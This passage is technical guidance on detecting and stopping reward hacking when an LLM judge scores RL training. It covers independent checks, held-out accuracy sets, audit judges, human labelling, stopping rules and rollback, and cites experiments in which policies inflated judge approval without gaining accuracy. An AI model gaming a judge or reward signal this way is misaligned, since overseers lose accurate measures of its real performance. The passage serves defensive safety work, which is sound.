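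The reward should include checks that the judge cannot influence. The training setup can run programs, compare calculations with known results, and give a judge of factual accuracy the source document. For tasks with a definite answer, the judge should solve the problem before grading. Where a check covers only part of the task, the judge can score only the rest. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, the policy judges only programs that have passed the tests, so a biased verdict can reward a clumsy method but not a program that fails them.

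The next safeguard is a set of held-out problems with known answers, used to measure accuracy during the run and never to supply reward. Rising reward on held-out prompts is no substitute, because the judge used in training also scores those prompts. In experiments by Zhou and Wang, the judge's approval of held-out answers rose while accuracy stayed flat. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses rising reward on held-out prompts as its main safeguard and does not yet report cross-judge or human agreement measurements.

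The developer should also keep a second judge that never supplies reward. For example, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* compared the policy's verdicts with those of an outside model, Kimi K2.5, on 200 pairs every 10 steps. Agreement was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 F1, where random choices would score about 0.5, and it slipped later in training. Such a decline can mean that the policy is becoming a worse judge or that the pairs are becoming harder to tell apart, so the developer should examine the disagreements.

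An audit judge that only reads the answers may be fooled along with the training judge, as Qwen3-14B was in Zhou's experiment. It should therefore solve the problem first or have access to evidence that the training judge lacks, and it should be unrelated to the policy and the source of the training data. The developer must not use it to pick the best of many checkpoints, because that selects for outputs it favors.

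On open-ended tasks, people have to supply the independent check. They should label a random sample of outputs at the start and at fixed points in the run, so the developer can estimate the judge's false positive rate each time. If people find 100 bad outputs in each of two samples, and the judge accepted 30 in the first and 50 in the second, the rate has risen by 2.9 standard errors, which is enough to act on.

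The developer should write down the stopping rules before the run starts, when nobody has a rising reward curve to defend. A reasonable rule is to stop if the judge's pass rate on held-out problems rises by 10 points without a clear rise in accuracy. In Zhou's five Gemma runs, with 256 problems each, this rule would have stopped the three runs with inflated pass rates, which rose by 16 to 21 points, and let the other two continue. The 10-point threshold needs to be adjusted for the task and the number of problems.

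Other changes are reasons to pause and read the outputs, such as a feature that spreads quickly among the highest-scoring answers, a growing number of refusals on one kind of question, or a continuing drop in agreement with the audit judge. The judge's explanations are also worth watching. In the debate study's runs without a critic, they shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the judge's checks became more superficial.

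After stopping a run, the developer should return to the last checkpoint before the reward and the independent measure diverged, and repair the judge before continuing. Restarting with the same judge and a new random seed may produce a clean run, but the judge's weakness remains, and the model may exploit it again in a longer run.
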